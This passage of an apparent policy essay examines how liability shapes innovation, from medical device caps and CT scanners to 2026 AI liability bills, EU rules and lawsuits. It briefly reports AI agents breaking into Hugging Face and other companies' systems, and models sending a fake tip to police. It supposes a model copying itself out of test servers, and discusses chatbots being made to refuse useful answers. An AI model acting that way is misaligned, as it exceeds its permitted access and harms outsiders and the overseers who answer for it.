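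| New technology | Extra price | Extra benefit to the patient | Change in the chance of a claim | Net gain if a claim costs the doctor $20,000 | Net gain if a claim costs the doctor $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer guidewire | $300 | $200 | −1 point | $100 | −$20 |
| Riskier procedure | $0 | $500 | +3 points | −$100 | $260 |

The cap leads the doctor to perform the procedure and skip the guidewire, when they would otherwise have bought the guidewire and avoided the procedure. A cap therefore shrinks the market for safer technologies and enlarges the market for riskier ones, so its overall effect on innovation depends on which change is larger. Insurance doesn't remove the effect, because it doesn't compensate doctors for the time, stress and reputational damage of a malpractice claim. Galasso and Luo cite an estimate that the average physician spends about 11% of a forty-year career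 with an open malpractice claim.

One study compared medical device patents across states from 1985 to 2005, when 25 states introduced or removed caps on damages against doctors. Patenting was about 14% lower when a cap was in force, or about four fewer patents a year in a state with the median number, 28. In the six most inventive states that adopted a cap, the gap became noticeable after five or six years. After Texas and Ohio removed their caps, patenting there rose relative to similar states. Caps had no clear effect on patents for nonmedical measuring instruments, so a general change in these states' economies is less likely to explain the result.

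The decline was concentrated in fields where malpractice claims are common, as the theory predicts. About 20% of surgeons and orthopedic specialists face a claim each year, and patenting in their fields fell sharply. In dentistry and optics, where the figure is below 3%, the effect was small and not statistically significant.

Companies sell devices across the country, so it is less obvious why a cap in one state should reduce inventions in that state. Galasso and Luo found little effect from caps in other states. Their explanation is that doctors invent many devices themselves. About 19% of the patents in a subsample from 1990 to 1996 listed a licensed physician as an inventor, and the estimated fall in patenting was twice as large for these patents as for the rest. Surgeons who worry less about being sued may put less effort into inventing a safer instrument. But if a surgeon in another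 state invents it instead, the country still gets the instrument, so a national cap might not reduce patenting by as much as 14%.

Damage caps reduced patents of middling quality but had no significant effect on the fifth that later inventors cited most or the fifth they cited least. In the model, some of the safer devices that doctors buy to avoid lawsuits do little for patients, so part of the decline in patents may have done little harm.

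Galasso and Luo attribute the effect to doctors' demand rather than makers' own liability, partly because, they argue, federal law already protected device makers from state lawsuits. That argument is not convincing for most devices. The Supreme Court didn't settle the question until 2008, after their data end, and its ruling gave no protection to devices that had gone through the lighter review. Most of the caps also applied to all injury lawsuits, so they could have reduced what makers expected to pay. Orthopedic implants attract lawsuits against both makers and surgeons, so the pattern across specialties can't fully separate the two explanations. The larger effect among physician inventors is better evidence for their explanation. Doctors' demand was probably the main cause, but makers' own liability may have contributed.

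### CT scans and the effect of publicity

Lawsuits also produce bad publicity, which could by itself encourage safer products. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, studied a case in which publicity increased suddenly while liability rules stayed the same. In October 2009, the Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during computed tomography (CT) brain scans. The hospital had set the scanner incorrectly. Over the next two years, The New York Times published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation.

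Before the scandal, even specialists knew little about the risk. In a 2002 survey, about three-quarters of radiologists and emergency doctors significantly underestimated the dose from a CT scan. In a similar survey in 2012, only a quarter of doctors did.

From 2010, patents on ways to control or reduce radiation rose by about 110% relative to other patents on X-ray and CT equipment. That comparison may overstate the increase if companies moved engineers to radiation control from other X-ray and CT projects. Relative to patents on more distant technologies, the increase was between 36% and 87%. FDA applications for radiation imaging devices also rose, by about 30%, and the growth came from devices whose descriptions mentioned the radiation dose.

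Doctors ordered about 20% fewer high-radiation scans relative to other imaging, but hospitals and clinics became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. The scare therefore reduced use of the scans and increased demand for safer scanners. Companies could respond quickly because part of the solution, a method of building images from much less radiation, had existed since the 1970s. Manufacturers had shelved it because it took 45 minutes per image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. After the scandal they invested heavily in it, although the images were at first slower to produce and harder to read.

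Ordinary product liability is unlikely to explain this response. The hospital had made the mistake, and the FDA found that GE and Toshiba, which made the scanners in the reported cases, had not broken its rules. Siemens, which had no part in the accidents, adopted the low-radiation method as quickly as GE did.

Liability may still have had some influence on manufacturers through the hospitals that buy their scanners. Galasso and Luo note that hospitals may want safer scanners partly to avoid paying for accidents, and news of overdoses would add to that concern. The FDA also recommended new safety features, and the industry adopted several as standards. The case shows that companies can respond strongly to a known danger without any change in liability law, but it can't show what publicity would achieve if hospitals faced no lawsuits and manufacturers had no regulator.

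Some of the rise in safety patents during lawsuits against device makers may have come from buyers learning about a danger rather than from makers expecting to pay damages. But without the lawsuits, buyers might never have learned of the danger.

### Who pays and what they can change

The studies of implants and damage caps seem to contradict each other, because innovation fell both when suppliers of implant materials faced more liability and when doctors faced less.

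The difference is in what the liable party could do about the risk. The suppliers couldn't make implants safer, so they stopped selling the materials. A doctor who fears lawsuits can instead buy safer equipment, which gives inventors a market for it.

Device makers fall between these cases. They can make a device safer, and they seem to do more research on how to do so during lawsuits. But they often wait to introduce the safer device because doing so may help the plaintiffs. The length of the lawsuits and the way courts treat redesigns contribute more to this problem than making the company pay for injuries.

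Galasso and Luo conclude that American product liability does not substantially reduce investment in innovation overall. The evidence supports that conclusion reasonably well for improvements to existing devices, but less well for new devices with unfamiliar risks. The positive results they cite come from Viscusi and Moore's correlation among manufacturers and from the liability of doctors, while the increase in high-risk approvals after *Riegel* suggests that makers' liability discourages some risky devices. Galasso and Luo say that the move toward safer products may hold back technologies with new kinds of risk, and that nobody has yet measured this effect.

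## Liability for frontier AI developers in 2026

AI models carry new kinds of risk too, and the law on who pays for the harm they cause is largely untested. In the summer of 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists similar incidents at OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic's Claude models got into outsiders' systems four times during testing, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May.

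The Trump administration wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to make AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But according to The Fulcrum's summary, the White House's framework for AI legislation opposes holding developers liable when someone else misuses their tools. It also asks Congress to avoid open-ended rules that could lead to excessive lawsuits. The administration supports liability in general but opposes it for misuse, which could produce some of the largest claims.

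### Negligence

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, already have a duty of reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that developers owe this duty to anyone their work foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have never used their products. A developer could be liable if, for example, a model wrote a computer worm during a test and the worm escaped because of weak security. It could also be liable if a user told a model to make money and the model hacked into bank accounts, or if a criminal built a worm with a model that lacked reasonable safeguards. In each case, the victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions.

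The general duty covers injury and property damage, while the duties for other kinds of harm are narrower. This is a large gap for AI agents, because much of the harm they can do is purely financial. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts recognize a duty when a model causes financial or emotional harm by behaving much like a serious human wrongdoer.

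Hacking law also has a gap, because the main federal statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor quoted by Stanciuc, says an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and current law might hold nobody responsible. That is a fair description when both the developer and the user were careful, but if either was careless, the victim may still have a negligence claim. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

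California's AB 316 stops companies from arguing that they are not liable because an AI system acted autonomously. It does not create strict liability. Companies can still argue, among other defenses, that they took ordinary care or that the harm was unforeseeable, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks AI legislation.

Courts could make frontier AI developers strictly liable without new legislation by treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like storing explosives. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this conceivable, since only a few companies develop frontier AI and the risks could be unusually large. But courts seldom add to the list of such activities, and they usually don't apply this rule to a manufacturer after it has sold a dangerous object.

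### Is a model a product?

Product liability would give victims more ways to sue, but only if an AI model counts as a product. Courts have usually decided that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object.

The most important exception so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the death of a 14-year-old user of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim go ahead. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* presents the ruling as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. But it is a weak precedent, because the judge made it before any trial and limited it to flaws in the app's design, excluding the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

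Winning this argument would also help victims less than it might seem, because most claims would concern a model's design or warnings, and American courts judge such claims much as they judge negligence. Liability is fully strict for manufacturing defects, but a model has no obvious equivalent of one, because all users of a given version get the same model.

The closest equivalent may be a model that behaves in a way nobody wanted. Under the "malfunction doctrine" in product liability, a jury can infer a defect from an accident that doesn't normally happen with a sound product. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar doctrine in negligence cases. A plaintiff could get a case to a jury by showing that a model had done something that would be a crime if a person did it, or had clearly fallen short of legitimate expectations of safety. That would make negligence somewhat stricter in practice,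 since developers would have to explain themselves more often.

### Misuse and shared blame

When a criminal uses a model to hurt someone, the developer can argue that the criminal was the legal cause. Courts increasingly accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many AI companies openly acknowledge that serious misuse is possible, which makes it harder for them to call it unforeseeable. A company's own safety warnings could count against it. But some courts have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. States may well reach different answers for AI.

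Responsibility is also hard to divide when nobody had a criminal purpose, because the developer trains the model but a customer decides what to do with it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for harm caused by rogue agents or how careful their developers must be. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a harder case in which a business builds an agent on an open model, runs it on another company's cloud, and harms a third company. The model's developer, the cloud provider, the business that built the agent, and the person who gave it the task could all share the blame.

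### The proposals compared

The main American proposals differ most in the harm they cover and in whether reasonable care would protect the developer.

| Proposal | Who could pay | Harm covered | Does reasonable care protect the developer? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Frontier AI developers | Catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or over $1bn in property damage | No | Model state bill, July 2026 |
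| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective frontier model | Often, because most tests of a defect depend on reasonableness | Model state bill, July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm by AI agents | No | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking | Yes, if they put reasonable limits on the model's hacking skills | Senate bill, October 2026 |
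| AI LEAD Act | Developers and some deployers | Harm from defective AI systems | Not against every claim | Senate bill, September 2025 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot developers and distributors | Injury to users | No | In Assembly committee, mid-November 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic risks | Probably, since it creates a duty of care | No published text as of mid-September 2026 |

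The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has proposed the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Victims would have to prove that a model caused the harm, but not that it was defective or that the developer was careless. The institute argues in its summary of the bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

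The bill applies to a company that has used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a single training run and controls a model capable of catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1bn in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or build up over 12 months across all of a developer's models, which makes the bill broader than its name suggests. A chatbot with a billion users would reach 100 deaths at a rate of one a year for every 10 million users, so scattered suicides could meet the threshold if families could prove that the chatbot caused them.

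The threshold also creates a sharp jump in liability. Under the bill, a careful developer would owe nothing for $900m of property damage but the full $1.1bn for $1.1bn of damage. The rule would give the developer no extra reason to prevent accidents that are sure to stay below the threshold.

Users, cloud providers and businesses that only deploy a model would not be liable under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them. The bill would also void contracts in which these customers promise to cover a frontier developer's liability. Some implant makers used similar promises to keep their suppliers, but the nonprofit worries that AI developers push liability onto small companies that can't test or fix the model.

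If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full damages from any of them. Suppose a model causes $2bn of damage, and the company that trained the original version is 30% responsible, while the company that made it more capable is 70% responsible. The first company would end up paying $600m if the second could pay its share, but the whole $2bn if the second were bankrupt.

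The bill has a separate rule for developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run or modify the model, and the developer can't take them back. The developer would be strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that involve the model or its descendants and happen within five years. This rule is oddly milder than the one for models that stay on the developer's own computers. The bill's general clause covers all catastrophic harm from frontier models, and it is unclear whether that clause would override the five-year limit.

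The bill also leaves liability for misuse partly unsettled. The summary cites help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm, and the bill bars the defense that a model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. But the bill has no clause on crimes by outsiders, so a developer could still argue that a terrorist was the legal cause of an attack.

The Future of Life Institute's second bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers less severe harm under a milder rule. It would define frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had altered the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Victims would still have to prove a defect. Courts would consider whether people could realistically have stopped the model, whether the developer had reasonable security, and how well it had tested the model before release. Following regulations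 would not by itself be a defense.

Developers would also have to keep their test results for six years, along with records of any decision to release a model despite known risks. If the records were missing, a court could assume that they would have counted against the developer. Viscusi's experiments with mock jurors suggested that companies have a reason not to write down their risk analysis. The bill would make it risky to leave out that analysis, but wouldn't stop a jury from punishing a developer because of an honest record.

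### The CLAIM Act and New Jersey's chatbot bill

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026 (Targeted News Service). The bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents cause harm.

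New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is just as strict but protects a different group, chatbot users. It would give providers a duty to ensure that their chatbots don't injure users, and Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that providers could be liable even if they took all reasonable care. The bill covers AI companions and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it applies to distributors as well as developers. Users could sue for actual damages and legal fees, and breaches of specified requirements could bring civil penalties of $5,000 each. A milder New Jersey bill, A5090, would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, but would excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts.

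In Shavell's analysis, the case for strict liability is strongest when the victims are strangers, as in the CLAIM Act. When the victims are customers, the case depends on whether they underestimate the danger. A5607 treats teenagers who confide in a chatbot the same as office workers who use one to edit memos, although the teenagers may well underestimate the danger and it is less obvious that the office workers do.

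Suppose a company's AI agent hacks into a retailer and causes $50m of losses, even though the agent's developer tested it carefully. Under negligence law, the retailer would recover nothing from the developer. The catastrophe bill wouldn't apply because the loss is too small, and A5607 wouldn't apply because the retailer wasn't using the agent. Of the strict liability proposals, only the CLAIM Act seems to cover this case.

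### Other federal bills and preemption

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, would also address the retailer's case, but under a test closer to negligence. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the liability would be criminal as well as civil and would extend to the agents' operators. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators want to give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

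Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin had earlier introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide. Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025) compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car. Under the bill, developers could face claims over design, warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a claim over an unreasonably dangerous defect could succeed even if the developer had taken all possible care.

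A business that deploys an AI system would be liable mainly for modifying or misusing it. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that such a business could ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and solvent. The Act would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Covering earlier harm would compensate victims but couldn't make past products safer.

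In March 2026 Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would allow similar product-style claims. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that plaintiffs would not have to show that a better alternative existed if a design was "manifestly unreasonable". This would go further than ordinary American design-defect law. Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill would instead protect developers from some claims when licensed professionals use their tools. PYMNTS reports that developers would have to publish key information about the tools' design to qualify.

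Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that companies would have a duty to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge such a decision in court. It is unclear whether victims could sue over a breach of the duty.

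The draft would also override state AI laws, and its effect on liability depends heavily on the wording. Congress had barred certain state "requirements" for medical devices, and the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that the word covered damages claims under state tort law. Similar wording for AI could bar many negligence claims, and if victims couldn't sue under the federal duty, developers would face less liability than they do now. A clause that protected ordinary tort law would avoid this.

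Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte released a narrower draft in June. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this preemption would last three years. The draft would probably block the catastrophe bill, which declares that development abnormally dangerous, but probably not general negligence law, because it applies to everyone.

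### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors of the AI LEAD Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Thune and Cruz will lose the positions from which they led the Senate talks.

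The Democrats' plans are still vague on liability. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report that they intend to require independent testing of advanced AI and may clarify when companies are responsible for harm, but it names no specific bill. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic AI risks on the same day as the CLAIM Act. That senator is now in line to lead the committee. President Trump could still veto a bill, and the CLAIM Act's strict rule goes well beyond the existing law that the administration prefers to rely on.

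The New Jersey bill advanced from the Assembly's public safety committee in October by a vote of 5–1, with one abstention. In mid-November it was before the Appropriations Committee and still needed votes in the full Assembly and the Senate. The state's legislative session continues through 2027, so the bill doesn't lapse in January.

### The European Union

The European Union has gone further than the United States toward treating AI as a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product whether or not it was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider the product's ability to learn when deciding this. If a case is too technically complex for a victim to prove a defect,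 a court may presume one if the victim shows it is likely.

This is stricter than American law on design defects, but in most cases a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defense could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often don't know what a new model can do.

The directive also leaves out much of the harm that agents cause. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not use it to recover its losses. Individuals can claim mainly for injury and for damage to their property or data, excluding property they use only for work and any data they use for work. The directive applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it would not normally cover an accident with a model that a company was still testing.

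The European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims bringing fault-based claims to get evidence and prove that a company's carelessness had led to the harm. It would not have created strict liability. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

On October 22, 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to revive proposed AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm like other manufacturers. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, whose maker nobody would call innovative. The revised Product Liability Directive already gives injured consumers much of the protection her comparison implies. She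 also wants a law that covers testing and development, which would address a real gap.

On the other side, the Swedish center-right member Arba Kokalari said that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But that law works mainly through regulators, who can fine companies, and doesn't give victims a right to compensation. National courts can also act without a new directive. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) describes a German ruling in June that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the facts themselves.

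### Lawsuits over users' deaths

AI companies have made many safety changes since families began to sue them. Court filings and the companies' own announcements give the following sequence.

| Date | Lawsuits and political pressure | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her son | Character.AI announces stronger protections for minors at almost the same time |
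| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, the company announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 2025 | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his death | OpenAI says the same day that it will add parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information on children's safety from seven companies | OpenAI launches the parental controls |
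| October 2025 | California regulates companion chatbots, and two senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven more lawsuits accuse OpenAI over deaths and mental harm | Character.AI's ban takes effect |

The safety changes cluster around the lawsuits, but the timing alone can't show that the companies made them because they expected to pay damages. A company can't design a safety feature in a day, so one that announced a feature on the day a family sued must have planned it earlier. It may have been preparing for the suit or reacting to the death itself.

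Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors a year after Garcia sued, but only one day after the senators introduced their bill. Expected damages, bad publicity and the threat of regulation could each explain the ban. Three weeks before the Raine family sued, OpenAI had announced break reminders and work on recognizing users in distress. Liability could still have influenced OpenAI, because it could have learned from the case against Character.AI.

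Meta was not a defendant in these cases, yet it also announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025. This suggests that publicity and political pressure had some effect of their own, as they did for CT scanners after the radiation scandal. But Meta may also have feared being sued next. The lawsuits probably contributed to the changes, partly by making the deaths widely known, but nobody can yet say how much the prospect of damages added.

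How much the changes protected anyone is just as uncertain. A ban on chats reduces the activity itself, but some teenagers may have moved to another chatbot.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, 2026) links the company's decline to the lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The bankruptcy is consistent with the fear that liability destroys AI companies, but it has other plausible causes. Google had hired the company's founders in 2024, much larger companies offered competing chatbots, and many of its youngest users had left because of the ban on open-ended chats. The lawsuits may have partly led to that ban, which makes the causes harder to separate.

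In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that a buyer had won its platform in a bankruptcy auction in early December with a bid of over $32m, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. Under-18s' accounts will not transfer to the buyer. The bid is about 3% of the company's former value of over $1bn, so anyone with a large unpaid claim may recover little. Buyers in such sales usually take over a business free of most old claims.

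### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). This argument concerns fault, so the case will test how much care courts expect of a frontier developer. It would provide little evidence about strict liability even if the state won.

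By late October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, Stanciuc reports. California had not yet sued, so its suit can't have prompted the proposal, but the break-in had already made some kind of liability likely, and Altman may have wanted to influence its form.

The timing of disclosures poses a similar problem. On October 9, a White House task force warned AI companies that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. Eastland notes that Anthropic had already disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The warning didn't prompt that disclosure, though earlier pressure may have. Liability could make companies less open, since a public account of an accident gives plaintiffs evidence.

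### Insurers and investors

Insurers have reacted to the uncertainty by limiting their coverage. The Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims (*Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*, 2025). AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

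An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could handle a loss of $400m or $500m at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers normally rely on losses being mostly independent, but one model can serve many businesses, so the same fault could produce claims from all of them.

These exclusions came before the strict liability bills of 2026 and the summer's break-in, so neither can have caused them. They also affect frontier developers less directly than they affect ordinary businesses that use AI. A business whose policy excludes AI claims may use less AI or demand more protection from its supplier, but there is little evidence yet of either.

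Frontier developers have had trouble buying enough insurance too. In *Insurers balk at multibillion-dollar claims faced by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025), the Financial Times reported that both companies had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Many of those claims concerned copyright, so they are stronger evidence of a general shortage of insurance for AI companies than of insurers' fear of accidents.

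Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026, gave it another reason to describe its legal risks. Companies that sell shares to the American public must disclose material risks, and investors can sue over misleading omissions. This encourages companies to list almost every risk, so a liability warning in a listing document is poor evidence that the company has changed its products.

The listing is more informative about Anthropic's ability to pay. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put the company's value at roughly $1.75tn after the first day of trading. A $1bn judgment would be less than 0.1% of that value but about 30 times the winning bid for Character.AI's platform.

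## Where the historical record applies to frontier AI and where it does not

No study has measured how liability changes what frontier AI developers build, so evidence from other industries is the best available guide. Those industries differ from AI in ways that affect how well that evidence applies.

| | Childhood vaccines | Small aircraft | Implant materials | Frontier AI in America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
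| Who approves the product before sale? | FDA | FAA | FDA for the implant, rarely for the material | Nobody |
| Who gets hurt? | Vaccinated children | Mostly pilots and passengers | Patients | Users and strangers |
| Can victims trace the harm to the product? | Often not | Usually | Sometimes | Depends on what records exist |
| Can the maker fix what it has already sold? | No | Only plane by plane | No | Yes, unless it has published the weights |

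### No approval before release

Most of the evidence that lawmakers can safely limit liability comes from products that a regulator had already approved. Vaccine makers still had to satisfy the FDA after Congress limited their liability in 1986, and aircraft makers still had to satisfy the FAA after Congress limited theirs in 1994. Philipson and colleagues' argument that lawsuits only add cost depends on a regulator demanding more safety than lawsuits would. California and New York require frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols, but nobody has to approve a model before its release. Limiting liability for AI would therefore remove much more of the legal pressure for safety than it did for vaccines. Even a rule requiring approval before sale would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

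A new regulator might not be enough to make frontier AI safe. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but could not write rules that do the same for frontier AI, unless they banned models above some level of capability. If so, a developer could follow every rule and still impose a large risk on other people.

Without a regulator, the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Weil doubts that courts can question that decision under negligence law. Courts don't ask whether a careful driver's trip was worth the danger. Similarly, Weil expects them to ask only whether a developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have released the model. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would make the developer pay for the harm its model caused, even if it had run those tests.

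Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, replies that courts can find that selling a product at all is negligent. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behavior. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

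Companies cannot escape liability just by doing what their rivals do. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio receiver, even though few tugboats carried one. That owner could have bought a radio, but if nobody has a reliable way to control an AI model, the only effective precaution may be to keep it off the market.

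Ramakrishnan is probably right about reckless releases. Weil's argument is stronger for a model that has passed every known test and is useful to millions but still carries a small chance of disaster. A drug that is too harmful for anyone is an easier case, and American courts have been unwilling to condemn whole categories of useful products. None of the historical studies tests which rule would lead to better release decisions.

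Courts might not accept that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous. Weil argues that training these models is plainly uncommon because so few companies can afford it, but accepts that people will dispute how much risk remains after reasonable care. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread until they are common. A rule limited to such capabilities would also be hard to apply. The ability to attack a power grid without human help seems to qualify, but the ability to find flaws in software is a less clear case, because the grid's defenders need it too.

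### Strangers and users

The products in the historical studies mostly injured the people who used them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews the economic theory and concludes that liability matters less in such cases, because customers already punish companies that sell dangerous products. For example, a developer that stopped its AI models from making up facts would win customers from its rivals, so developers work on this problem even without the threat of lawsuits.

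Competition does much less to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly hurt third parties, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's test servers and commits major cybercrimes. Trout thinks developers neglect these risks, and cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is weak evidence, since experts may want more research however much companies already spend.

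This difference strengthens the case for strict liability when AI harms strangers, but it also makes most of the historical results a poorer guide. The closest measured case is hazardous waste, where Austin and Alberini found that strict liability reduced accidental releases, though only under one method of analysis.

Strangers and users can also benefit from AI in ways that developers can't charge for, which is Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine, and the answers are worth $20 to each of them (the numbers are invented). One person uses the information for self-harm, and under strict liability the developer must pay $10m. The answers are worth $20m in total, so society still gains $10m. But if the developer earns 5 cents an answer, it makes only $50,000 and would do better to program the chatbot to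 refuse. Under negligence, it can keep answering as long as a court would find the answers reasonable.

Shavell and Weil would deal with this by subsidizing activities whose benefits spread to others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't help. That is correct in the example, because a developer that received $1bn a year from the government would still lose $10m by answering. The subsidy would have to depend on which questions the chatbot answered, and no agency could realistically run such a scheme.

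Drug labels provide some support for Ramakrishnan's argument. Fear of liability leads drug companies to list almost every risk, and developers might make chatbots overcautious for the same reason. The effect could be smaller for chatbots, because developers lose users when a chatbot is unhelpful, while a long label costs a drug company almost nothing.

The objection applies mainly to answers and tools that people misuse. It is much weaker when an agent breaks into a company that nobody asked it to attack, since the break-in benefits nobody. Strict liability for such conduct could still lead developers to restrict useful kinds of autonomy. Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow form of strict liability for egregious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide, so the two sides are closer on these cases than on misuse.

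### Tracing the harm to a model

The Bendectin lawsuits were expensive and did nothing for safety, because the drug probably hadn't caused the birth defects. The case for liability is stronger in this respect for AI agents that run on a developer's servers, because the developer can record what they do, which should reduce disputes about what caused a harm.

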